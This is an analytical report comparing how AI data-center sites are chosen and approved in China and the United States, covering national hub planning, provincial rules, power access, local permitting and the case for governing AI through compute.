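# Where AI data centers are built in China and the United States: state planning, market choice and the governance of compute

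## What is being sited, and who decides in each country

An AI data center is a building or group of neighboring buildings that houses chips designed for training and running artificial intelligence models. The United States and China have the two largest stocks of these chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 75% of the capacity in its worldwide dataset to the United States and 15% to China. China's government has named eight regions as national computing hubs and steers new data centers toward them under a program called East Data, West Computing, which it launched in February 2022. The United States has no such national hubs, and American companies look for land with enough electricity nearby, negotiate with the local utility and apply for permits, one site at a time. The choice of site influences how quickly a country can add computing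 capacity ("compute"), how construction affects its electricity grid, and how easily its government can find out what companies are doing with the machines.

### What an AI data center needs

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and public records, counts several buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware, share an owner or operator, and stand close together (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb). AI data centers place heavier demands on the grid than ordinary ones. According to interface's *From Chips to Grids*, a European policy analysis, AI clusters use specialized chips, draw several times more power per rack, and run long jobs at high intensity. A cluster of 100 to 300 megawatts (MW) behaves much like an energy-intensive factory.

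Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a data center with a gigawatt of computing equipment at about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Developers therefore have good reason to pay more for a site that will get power sooner, because the chips generate no revenue until they are running.

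The power comes in through a substation, and rows of diesel generators usually provide backup. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so large cooling units surround the buildings or cover their roofs. A site also needs fiber-optic lines to the rest of the network and technicians to keep the servers running, which remote places may lack. Stokols (2025), in *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan*, lists the cost of new fiber and the shortage of skilled staff among the limits on China's inland sites.

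### Measuring a site

Developers and governments describe data centers in units that are easy to confuse. IT power is the electricity that servers, network switches and storage can draw, excluding cooling. Suppose a site holds 100,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each, or 100 MW in all. Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of a server multiply this figure by 1.53, and the equipment between servers by a further 1.14, which gives about 174 MW of IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add roughly 40%, so the whole site needs about 244 MW at its peak. Average use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

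Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures that last step by dividing a facility's total electricity use by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a perfect score would be 1. Epoch AI recorded 288 MW of total capacity and 206 MW of IT power, a peak ratio of 1.4, when two buildings were running at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips. Operators normally report an average over a year, which tends to be slightly lower because cooling works hardest on hot days. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official average of 1.34 for China's very large facilities. Google reported 1.09 for its own in 2025. A low PUE means a facility wastes little electricity on cooling, but PUE doesn't measure whether the chips are doing useful work.

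Chip capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI calculates a site's total by dividing its maximum rate of 8-bit operations by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ a second, the rate of a single H100. The same two Abilene buildings could perform 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so they count as about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Power is an imperfect guide to this number because some chips do more computing per watt than others. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than the Colossus 2 site in Memphis (1,037 MW against 946) but less compute (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1.1 million).

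Chinese statistics measure computing capacity in EFLOPS, a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. How many chips an EFLOPS represents depends on the number format, which is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. According to Pilz and colleagues, the first Colossus had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation and reached 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations a second in 16-bit format, which is 200 EFLOPS, or one for every thousand chips. In 8-bit format the same chips run about twice as fast, so about 500 of them make an EFLOPS. Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* reports a national total of 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026 without giving the format, so the figure could represent 2.2 million H100s or half as many. The larger number is more likely, since the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) labeled the official total for March as 16-bit.

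### Why some computing can move far from its users

Training fits a model to its data. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips at once, and these need to be close to one another because they constantly exchange intermediate results. They can be far from users, since no customer is waiting for an answer. Using a finished model to answer requests, called inference, takes far fewer chips per request, and someone is often waiting for the result. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes inference as generally more sensitive to latency (the delay between a request and its answer), though it names exceptions such as document review and meeting summaries.

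*AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (Luo and Yang, 2026) gives a way to work out how far a computing site can be from its users. It adds up four delays: from the user to a nearby server, from that server to the distant site, in the queue there, and in the computation itself. The second delay recurs each time the server and the site exchange data. Light takes about a millisecond to cover 200 km of fiber, and where measurements are missing, Luo and Yang add a fixed 20 milliseconds for routing. A site 2,000 km away, somewhat farther than Guizhou is from Beijing, thus adds about 30 milliseconds per exchange.

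Whether that delay matters depends on the task. Luo and Yang assume that interactive chat can tolerate a total delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds and may need two exchanges. The distant site would use up 60 milliseconds, more than half of the tightest budget. A background agent that makes ten exchanges would lose 300 milliseconds out of a budget of 5 to 60 seconds, which nobody would notice. Batch jobs can wait for minutes or hours. These budgets are assumptions in a stylized simulation, which also accounts for obstacles other than delay, including data-transfer charges, legal limits on where data may go, and the need to rebuild a conversation's stored state at a new site.

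Measurements suggest that waiting for a busy chip sometimes delays a response more than distance does. In August 2025 and again in January 2026, Martin and Dogar (2026, *WANSpec*) sent short requests from seven of Amazon's cloud regions to a small Claude model hosted in six, and collected more than 900,000 response times. The typical response came fastest from the user's own region. But among the slowest 5% of requests, users in three regions would have got faster responses from another continent. Martin and Dogar attribute this to queues for busy chips. They could not see inside Amazon's systems, but network connection times stayed steady in the second round, which supports their explanation.

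A country can therefore put training and much background work almost anywhere with power and fiber, while the most interactive services favor placing some capacity closer to cities. China's planners made this division policy in 2021, when they assigned "non-real-time" computing, such as offline analysis and backup, to Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. *InFactPlanner* (2026) predicts a similar mix more generally, with very large central sites and many smaller ones near users.

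### Who decides

Four kinds of decision go into a site, and each country divides them among different bodies.

| Decision | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| National direction | NDRC, with the cyberspace, industry and energy agencies | No national siting plan; federal agencies offer some land and regulate interstate power transmission |
| Land, permits and tax breaks | Provinces and cities | Counties, cities and states |
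| Electricity | State grid companies and power producers | Utilities and regional grid operators, sometimes with on-site power plants |
| Construction and operation | State telecom operators, private platforms and data-center firms | Developers and cloud companies |

In China, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, leads the planning. It issued the 2021 plan that established the hubs, together with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Energy Administration. MIIT also sets national targets for computing capacity. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports the latest one.

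Provinces carry out these plans, but they also start their own. Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces, was promoting itself as a center for cloud computing years before the national program existed, and only later gained national recognition as a hub. Stokols recounts that a provincial leader proposed a new development zone there in 2011, and the central government approved it in 2014. The province offered data centers five-year tax exemptions and a reduced corporate tax rate. The zone's administrators also worked with the provincial grid company, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Southern Power Grid, to open up the local electricity market.

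The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, do much of the building. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) describes China Mobile as deploying gigawatt-scale parks. Stokols expects the more remote hubs in Gansu and Ningxia to have trouble attracting anyone else, which suggests that state companies build where private investors are reluctant to. Private firms have their own reasons for choosing a site. Alibaba opened a major data center in Zhangbei County, near Beijing, in 2016, five years before planners designated a cluster in the surrounding city of Zhangjiakou. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that Envision, a private green-technology company, opened a campus in Inner Mongolia in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts.

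In the United States, companies initiate projects, and a single site can involve several of them. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, SoftBank is among the investors, and other firms construct the buildings and supply the power. The developer needs a utility to serve the site and, in many regions, a grid operator to study its effect on the wider network. It also needs local permits, typically for construction, water use and air pollution from diesel generators. States compete for projects with tax breaks, as Michigan did in 2024.

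The federal government has a narrower role. The Department of Energy identified 16 possible data-center sites on federal land in April 2025, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ruled that December on data centers that connect directly to power plants. These decisions expand or limit developers' options but do not assign projects to particular places. Many American authorities can stop or delay a data center, but none can order one to be built.

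"Planned" and "market-led" therefore describe tendencies. Chinese planners can favor a region, but they depend on provinces that want investment and companies that want customers. In the United States, companies choose their own sites, although public bodies control much of what makes a site usable.

### Why the location of chips matters for governing AI

Trained models and algorithms are hard to regulate, because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy and a published algorithm cannot be withdrawn. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is a better target for regulation, for four reasons.

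Compute is detectable, because training advanced models takes thousands of chips in buildings that use conspicuous amounts of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of 100 MW or more existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off its user, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. A very small number of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, which gives governments another place to check the numbers. A government that uses these properties could see who is able to build powerful models, influence who gets computing capacity, and enforce rules. Location determines which government can do this, because each data center falls under a particular jurisdiction and depends on a particular grid.

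The argument has limits. Sastry and colleagues disagree about which of these powers governments ought to use, and they warn of threats to privacy and excessive concentration of control. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can also distill an existing model into a cheaper one. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that current thresholds, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, count training compute and so miss the capability that developers gain by using more compute for inference. Companies short of electricity may also split a training run across several sites.

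A data center's location also doesn't show who is using it, because customers can rent chips remotely, even from another country if the provider allows it. Stokols interviewed an executive in Beijing whose firm had a subsidiary in one of China's hubs. The subsidiary's business was probably AI training on Nvidia chips that American export controls restrict. The case for compute governance is therefore strongest for the largest concentrations of advanced chips, and it weakens as sites get smaller and models need less compute to run.

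### Four tests

The two siting systems can be compared on speed, energy access and overbuilding. Speed is the time from the decision to build until the chips are running. A press release or a finished building shell does not count as completion. Energy access is how much electricity a site can get, how soon, and on what terms. Overbuilding includes racks without servers, idle chips, and projects that reserve a place in line for grid power but never start construction.

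Accountability is the test that bears most directly on AI rules. A government passes it if it can establish what chips a site holds, who owns them, who is using them and for what purpose, and can hold someone responsible for the result. Users are harder to identify than owners. Epoch AI's database covers 96 large sites, most of them American. It lists an owner of the chips at 86 sites and a user at only 71, and some of those names are marked as speculative.

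## How China chooses and approves data-center sites

In China, several government bodies make decisions about a data center before anyone installs a server. The national government designates a region, the province decides where large sites belong within it, a city assembles the land, and energy officials review how much power the project will use. The developer also needs financing and a customer. Companies still choose among the approved locations, and some chose theirs years before the national government designated the regions.

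### Hubs and clusters

The map of national hubs dates from May 2021, when the NDRC and three other agencies issued the implementation plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*. Under the plan, officials are to coordinate their policies on land, energy, water and electricity for data centers. One of its stated purposes is to prevent a rush of construction that exceeds demand.

The eight hubs are Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macau, Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. The first three surround the richest cities of the east coast, and Chengdu-Chongqing includes the two biggest cities of western China. Only the last four are in the kind of remote region where people usually picture these hubs.

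Within the hubs, planners marked out ten clusters where construction is supposed to concentrate. Those in the eastern hubs are often well outside the main cities. Among them, Stokols lists Zhangjiakou, which serves Beijing from the hills to its northwest; Wuhu, up the Yangtze from Shanghai; and Shaoguan, in northern Guangdong. The program therefore pushes computing outward from the eastern cities as well as westward, and a fair test of its results has to allow for both.

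Officials now call the layout "8+10+3". The 3 stands for zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). More than 70 data corridors link the hubs with other regions. A national service platform is connecting local platforms in 31 provincial-level regions so that a company in one province can rent capacity in another. Remote hubs depend on these links because few of their customers are nearby.

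### From provincial plan to building site

Provinces apply the map by setting conditions for developers. The Inner Mongolia government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), a set of rules for the region's Horinger cluster, directs new data centers with 3,000 or more standard racks to the cluster "in principle". At 2.5 kilowatts a rack, a common Chinese standard, the threshold is about 7.5 MW, so every large AI site is far above it. Officials apply the rule through "window guidance", or informal instructions to companies. The rules do not forbid a project of this size outside the cluster, but it loses the region's support policies.

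Inside the cluster, a developer can expect low power prices and a grid that planners have extended ahead of demand. An AI computing center that costs at least 10 billion yuan and exceeds 10 exaflops can also receive a quota for new renewable power once it is running. In return, a new facility must keep its PUE below 1.2, well under the official average for China's very large facilities. The region is phasing out older facilities whose average yearly PUE exceeds 1.5. At least 80% of the electricity must come from green sources. The rules took effect on June 7, 2024, and run for three years.

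The 80% requirement also applies to new data centers across the national hubs. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg report on research by the energy analysts BloombergNEF (BNEF), explains that operators can meet it by connecting directly to wind or solar plants or by buying green energy certificates. An operator that buys certificates may still draw coal power from the local grid. A data center with efficient cooling, and therefore a low PUE, can also run on coal power. Zhang, Li and Wang found in *Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration* that the program could save significant energy, but that its effect on carbon emissions varied between routes and was not always favorable.

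Hub status also comes with utilization targets. Officials usually measure utilization by the rack-up rate, which the Beijing government's glossary, *名词解释*, defines as racks in use divided by all racks. A rack of old storage servers therefore counts the same as a rack of AI chips. Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, told Yang and He (2022) that filling empty racks in central and western China had been one of the program's starting points. Their article, *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*, also reports that the western hubs were writing entry standards for their clusters and giving priority to upgrading existing data centers.

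The next step is acquiring land, which Yang and He followed in Qingyang, a city in Gansu that the program had newly added as a hub site. In the first half of 2022, the city drew up detailed plans, acquired land for its reserve and began laying out an industrial park of more than 17,000 mu (about 11 square kilometers). Private data-center companies inspected the site and negotiated with the city. China Mobile and China Telecom were already building projects worth 214 million and 447 million yuan, respectively. By the middle of 2022, the city had started seven projects with a combined investment of just under 2 billion yuan. It aimed to add 150,000 standard racks, which would draw 375 MW, by the end of 2023.

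This speed is hard on people who live on the land, and they have few ways to object. MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats* mentions farmers whom officials relocated for the site at Zhongwei, in Ningxia, and warns that the project could leave them with costly, little-used data centers if customers stay away. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* describes multistory data centers going up on farmland in Inner Mongolia. A 72-year-old farmer there said the construction did not affect his fields and was good for the area. CBS News also notes that the Chinese government rarely tolerates protest, so a lack of visible opposition is weak evidence of consent.

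Eastern cities use energy review to turn down data centers. Shanghai invites proposals for new data centers, checks them against its construction guidelines and submits them to a panel of experts. It then publishes a list of the projects that may use energy, with the applicant, address, number of racks and design power of each. In *上海市经济信息化委关于支持新建数据中心项目用能指标的通知* (2021), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization approved the first phase of a public cloud center in Lingang, at 3,000 racks and 18 MW. Two years later, the commission (2023) listed "phase 1.2" from the same applicant, again at 3,000 racks and 18 MW. Several other projects on both lists are the same size. A developer who wants a gigawatt would need more than 50 approvals of that size, which is a strong reason to look for a site elsewhere.

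BNEF ranks the Yangtze River Delta as China's most competitive region for data centers, based on a score that covers connectivity, land permits and energy, but expects energy quotas and high electricity costs to hold back its growth. Planners thus influence where data centers are built by rationing power in the east and offering it on good terms in the hubs further inland.

According to BNEF, large projects now also need national approval before construction can begin, a rule meant to limit speculative and duplicate projects. This gives Beijing a veto over sites that provinces and companies have already agreed on. Provinces still find ways to pursue their own plans. The Chongqing government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), for instance, sets a target of 100,000 petaflops of AI compute by 2027 and encourages companies to help build a "Chongqing (Xinjiang)" computing base. Xinjiang has plenty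 of wind and sun but is not one of the eight hubs.

### Money and customers

The central government pays for only part of the construction. Stokols reports that by August 2024 it had put 44 billion yuan into the program, out of total investment of more than 200 billion. Cities add smaller sums. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for vouchers that help customers pay for computing, according to Lian (2026). The city has also created a 3 billion yuan industry fund.

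Some of this support goes to customers who buy computing. Under Inner Mongolia's 2024 rules, a company, university or research institute that spends at least a million yuan a year on computing through the Horinger cluster's trading platform can get 30% back, up to 2 million yuan. That might persuade a university laboratory to try a distant provider, but it would matter little to the companies behind the largest sites. In August 2026 Inner Mongolia signed 12 computing projects worth 186.46 billion yuan, an average of more than 15 billion each, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. The participants included ByteDance's cloud business, the chip designer Cambricon and China Telecom.

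Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Ma suggests that Chinese firms may spend less partly because they rely heavily on state-backed data centers.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan and the 2 trillion yuan draft

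China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for deepening the East Data, West Computing program and building an integrated national computing network, according to Global Times. In April 2026 the leadership placed that network among six kinds of national infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipelines and logistics.

The plan also tries to correct earlier problems, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford. It aims to pool computing nationally and send work to underused data centers, and to stop local officials from wasting money on ill-considered projects. For years, those officials raced to meet digital targets, often without regard for the local grid.

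A separate five-year plan for energy followed in late June 2026. Ma notes that the previous energy plan repeatedly used the term "data centers" and classed them as new infrastructure, while the new one uses "computing power" and treats it as an electricity load that planners should connect to clean energy, partly through direct lines. From this change, Ma infers that Beijing wants data centers to absorb surplus wind and solar output. If so, planners have a reason to favor the northwest that has little to do with AI companies' needs.

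The largest proposed sum comes from a leak. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported on June 9 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) adds that sovereign debt would help finance them and at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese.

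Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the figure to January 2025, when the NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT issued guidelines on data infrastructure and officials said the work would drive about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium China may well be right about the figure's origin, but a forecast of total investment is less of a commitment than a blueprint that assigns operators and funding. The sum comes to about $60 billion a year, far less than the $760 billion in capital spending that Trivium China says the big American cloud companies plan for 2026 alone.

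The blueprint's status does not appear to have changed since June. Xinhua described the national network at length in September 2026 and did not mention the 2 trillion yuan. The blueprint remains a reported draft, so its money should not be counted as committed.

### Has the program moved compute?

*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a July 2026 article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the program has barely changed where China's data centers are built. They cite a 2025 ranking of provinces from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. The top three, Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, are all in the east. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia come next, and the rest of the top ten includes Shanghai, Zhejiang and Beijing. In their view, China, like other countries, is building on cheaper land just outside rich cities.

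Irene and Nick's explanation starts with cost. The NDRC justified the program partly on the grounds that electricity can make up 70% of a data center's operating costs, but those costs exclude the chips and the building. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity is only about 5% of a 400 MW facility's total cost over three years. Staffing is another obstacle, since 87.5% of China's data-center workers were in the north, east and south in 2021. (Chinese statistics usually count Inner Mongolia as part of the north, so the figure is weaker evidence of a staff shortage there than in Gansu or Guizhou.) They also cite a March 2026 report in a newspaper under MIIT, which found that some western hubs still had mainly general-purpose computing.

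The provincial ranking is weaker evidence than it first appears. Hebei, which ranks first, contains Zhangjiakou, and Guangdong contains Shaoguan. Both are clusters in the program, so a data center built in either one follows the plan while adding to an eastern province's total. The ranking also includes data centers that companies built near their customers long before 2022, so it could stay much the same for years even if every new project went west.

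More than half of China's data-center pipeline was in the north and northwest by September 2026, according to BNEF, although these regions had a much smaller operating fleet. BNEF expects them to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028 and to hold about a third of it by 2030. Ma's map of major clusters, drawn from public sources, shows the largest in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia and smaller ones in the Yangtze River Delta and Guangdong. The map and the provincial ranking can both be accurate, because a province can have many data centers without having the largest clusters.

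Inner Mongolia's computing capacity has grown quickly, but the available figures give no sign that it gained on the rest of China between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The region had 116,000 petaflops of AI compute in July 2025, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia accelerates green computing infrastructure construction* (2025), and 297,000 in May 2026, when Global Times put its share at about one-seventh of the national total. That is a rise of about 150% in less than a year. Over roughly the same period, the national total rose by 177% to 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, which implies about 790 EFLOPS a year earlier. Inner Mongolia's share was therefore about 15% in mid-2025 and about 14% in spring 2026. This small drop means little, because the months do not match exactly and the two sets of statistics may use different number formats. The case that compute is shifting toward Inner Mongolia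 rests mostly on unfinished projects.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "west". A ChinaTalk reader replied to the article that in Chinese economic policy the term often means less-developed regions, and that the program is meant to relieve crowded coastal cities. *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, similarly says that the initiative aims to have "less-developed inland regions" store and process data. On that reading, a data center in Zhangjiakou is a success. This is consistent with the 2021 plan, which put three hubs on the coast from the start. But it also makes it harder for the program to fail, since nearly any large site outside a major city would count as a success, including many that companies would have built anyway.

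Dong, Dong and Ma (2026), in *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素*, treat the East Data, West Computing program as a natural experiment to estimate what would have happened without it, using Chinese listed companies from 2014 to 2023. They find that the program led companies to make more use of data, promoted regional growth and reduced imbalances between regions. However, their main measure comes from the text of annual reports, which shows how managers write about data, not where their companies' computing takes place. The data also end just as demand for AI computing was taking off.

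### Ulanqab

Ulanqab is a city of fewer than two million people in Inner Mongolia, about 350 km northwest of Beijing. It lies at least partly inside the designated Horinger cluster, which is named after a district near Hohhot. Inner Mongolia's 2024 rules define the cluster as the Horinger New Area and the Jining Big Data Industrial Park, and Jining is Ulanqab's urban district. China Daily also describes the cluster as including major parks in both Hohhot and Ulanqab. In May 2026 the cluster held 291,000 of Inner Mongolia's 315,000 petaflops, or 92%, so the policy of concentrating large sites there appears to be working.

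Huawei was the first big company to choose Ulanqab, deciding in 2013, long before the policy, to build its cloud data center for northern China there. Interconnected's *Why China's road to self driving goes through Inner Mongolia* credits that decision with drawing in the companies that followed. Alibaba opened its first project there in 2020. But a manager at VNET, a private data-center operator, recalled that the area was "still pretty desolate" when he went looking for a site in 2022, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*. VNET's first phase began operating in October 2024.

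Since then the city has signed projects rapidly. It had attracted 31 data centers by January 2024, according to China Daily's *31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'* (2024). By the end of 2025 it had 84 projects worth more than 500 billion yuan, according to an AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in North China became an AI powerhouse* (2026). Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* reports 109 projects worth more than 700 billion yuan in one of the city's development zones by autumn 2026. That zone's total equals more than a third of the 2 trillion yuan in the reported national draft, which is a good reason to read signed totals as ambitions.

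Local authorities count 720,000 racks built and 460,000 in operation. Data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average draw of about 920 MW. That was 85.2% more than a year earlier. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes Chinas data center landscape* reports more than thirty data centers visible in the main development zone, with more under construction.

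Individual campuses account for much of the planned growth. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates from satellite images that VNET's campus has 221 MW of IT power, projects 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027, and identifies ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips. Envision plans 2 GW at its campus. The AI company DeepSeek is reportedly planning another 1 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Together, the three plans total 3.7 GW, four times the average draw of all the city's data services in early 2026.

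The companies give mostly practical reasons for their choice of site. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that demand exceeded the capacity of its Ulanqab facilities in late 2023, and that the industry's main bottleneck had moved from processors to storage and then to power supply. Electricity can therefore matter more than a 5% share of costs suggests, because a company that cannot get power for its chips loses far more than the price of the electricity. Power was also cheaper in Ulanqab than in Zhangjiakou, and Ulanqab's average temperature of 4.3°C makes cooling easier. UCloud, another tenant, cites cooling, energy, network delay and local suppliers.

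Distance from Beijing also matters, as Irene and Nick rightly argue. Data takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between Beijing and Ulanqab, and the fast train takes under two hours. Ulanqab has the land and wind of a remote region with much of the convenience of an outer suburb, so the appeal of the far west may have had little to do with its success.

Envision names the national program among its reasons, although it loosely calls Ulanqab itself one of the eight hubs. Designation probably helped, since it brought priority for large sites, cheap power and a grid built ahead of demand. But Qingyang received cluster status under the same program, and it is in one of the provinces where Stokols doubted that private investors would follow the state telecom operators. The planners could make it easier to build in Ulanqab, but the city already had its location and an eight-year head start.

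## How American developers find sites and win permits

American developers have no official list of clusters to start from. They have to find a place that can supply enough power and win approvals from several bodies, most of them local. Most large projects, such as a 300 MW campus, go through all of the same steps, though the order varies and companies often work on several at once to save time.

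### From a map to a building

The developer first searches maps for high-voltage lines, substations and power plants, with the fiber routes it needs nearby, and rules out floodplains, steep ground and protected land. Nobody outside the company can stop the project at this point, and few people know it exists.

Next, the company pays the landowner for an option, which is the right to buy the land later at an agreed price. If the project fails, the company loses only that payment. The owner can refuse, but the public often doesn't hear about the deal. In Tucson, Arizona, officials and a utility signed nondisclosure agreements over a proposed data center, and residents learned of it only later, according to KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026), an opinion piece. Secrecy can hurt the developer later. The consultancy Carbon Direct, in *Why AI data centers are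 being blocked*, concludes that the political outcome is largely settled once a project reaches its first public hearing against organized opponents, and that late offers of community benefits consistently fail to change it.

The utility then studies whether its grid can carry the load. It can delay the project until there is capacity, or make the company pay for new equipment. Some developers try to bypass the local utility. One company near Las Vegas plans to buy power from outside Nevada rather than wait in line for service, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land*.

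Residents have the most influence during rezoning. A planning or zoning commission usually holds hearings and makes a recommendation, and an elected council or county board decides. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a survey of local opposition up to March 2025, describes two such cases. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus, but the city council approved it two months later. In Powhatan County, Virginia, the planning commission put off a 300 MW project in July 2024. The county approved it three to two that October, but the utility still had to build a substation and power lines, which opponents could also contest.

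Local approval isn't always final. Opponents of the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway project in Prince William County, Virginia, filed at least three lawsuits after the county rezoned the land. Officials in King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project in December 2023, and within months a newly elected board voted to renegotiate the agreement. A company can avoid this risk by choosing land where zoning rules already allow data centers. Charlotte, North Carolina, allows them by right in eight zoning districts, so developers there need no council vote, as TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026) explains.

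The campus also needs air permits for its generators and a water supply for cooling. State environmental agencies and local water authorities can refuse these or set conditions. Southern Nevada's water authority bans evaporative cooling, so the project near Las Vegas would use air cooling and a closed loop filled once with 400,000 gallons. Enforcement is sometimes weak. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that the Colossus 2 site was criticized for having 59 gas turbines without permits.

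States, counties and cities decide how to tax data centers. Texas exempts qualifying data-center equipment from its 6.25% state sales tax if the developer invests at least $200 million over five years and creates 20 qualifying jobs in the county, as Saxena (2026) notes in *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site has about $26 billion worth of servers and networking equipment, so the exemption could save its owner about $1.6 billion. If officials refuse such terms, the developer may build in another state instead.

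Once the company has its permits and starts building, local officials have little power to stop the project, but suppliers can still delay it. A contractor told Construction Dive (2026) that electrical equipment often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive, so a finished building shell may stand without power.

### What draws data centers to a place

In a 2026 *Nature Cities* study of 4,283 American data centers, Ancona and colleagues found that 97.5% are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas, the official categories for a city or town and the surrounding counties tied to it. The rest are on average only 8.5 miles from an urban edge.

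That claim is too strong. Metropolitan areas consist of whole counties, including farmland, so Stargate Abilene counts as urban. The percentages are also based on the number of facilities rather than megawatts, so a small server building in Chicago has the same weight as a gigawatt campus.

The strongest predictor of where data centers were located was how much electricity local generators could produce. Data centers also clustered near IT workers and fast internet connections, while local water shortages seemed to matter less. Developers were drawn to closed coal plants near cities because the power lines and grid connections remain after a plant shuts. Data centers under development were twice as likely to be in cities that overlap with "energy communities" as in other cities. A 2022 federal policy singled out these communities for clean-energy investment. These are correlations, and big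 cities tend to have power plants, technicians and customers together.

Tommy Pan Fang and Shane Greenstein distinguish two kinds of data center that the 97.5% figure combines. Colocation centers rent space to many firms, while cloud centers belong to a company such as Amazon or Google that sells computing over the internet. They used county-level data from 2018 and 2019 to model how population density, industry mix and operating costs predict where new centers open. Colocation centers opened near their customers, and every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people had at least one. Cloud companies put very large sites in a few less crowded regions with cheap power, land and construction. Rice Business' *What Really Drives Data Center Location Decisions in the U.S.?* concludes that reliable power, water and internet capacity attract data centers more than tax incentives do. The data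 predate the AI boom, but AI training, like the cloud centers, needs scale and can be located far from customers.

It is harder to establish how much room is left. Janosov (2026), in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?*, divides the contiguous United States into 4,348 hexagons and finds 40 that already host "hyperscale" demand, meaning at least 20 MW. Every other hexagon gets one score for how closely its power infrastructure resembles that of the 40, and another for its climate, terrain and land use. The lower score decides whether a hexagon passes, so a cool climate can't make up for a missing power line. Janosov then multiplies the area of the hexagons that pass by the power density of existing sites and adds current demand of 4.5 to 5 GW. This gives a national ceiling of 24 to 78 GW, while a second method gives 26 to 106 GW.

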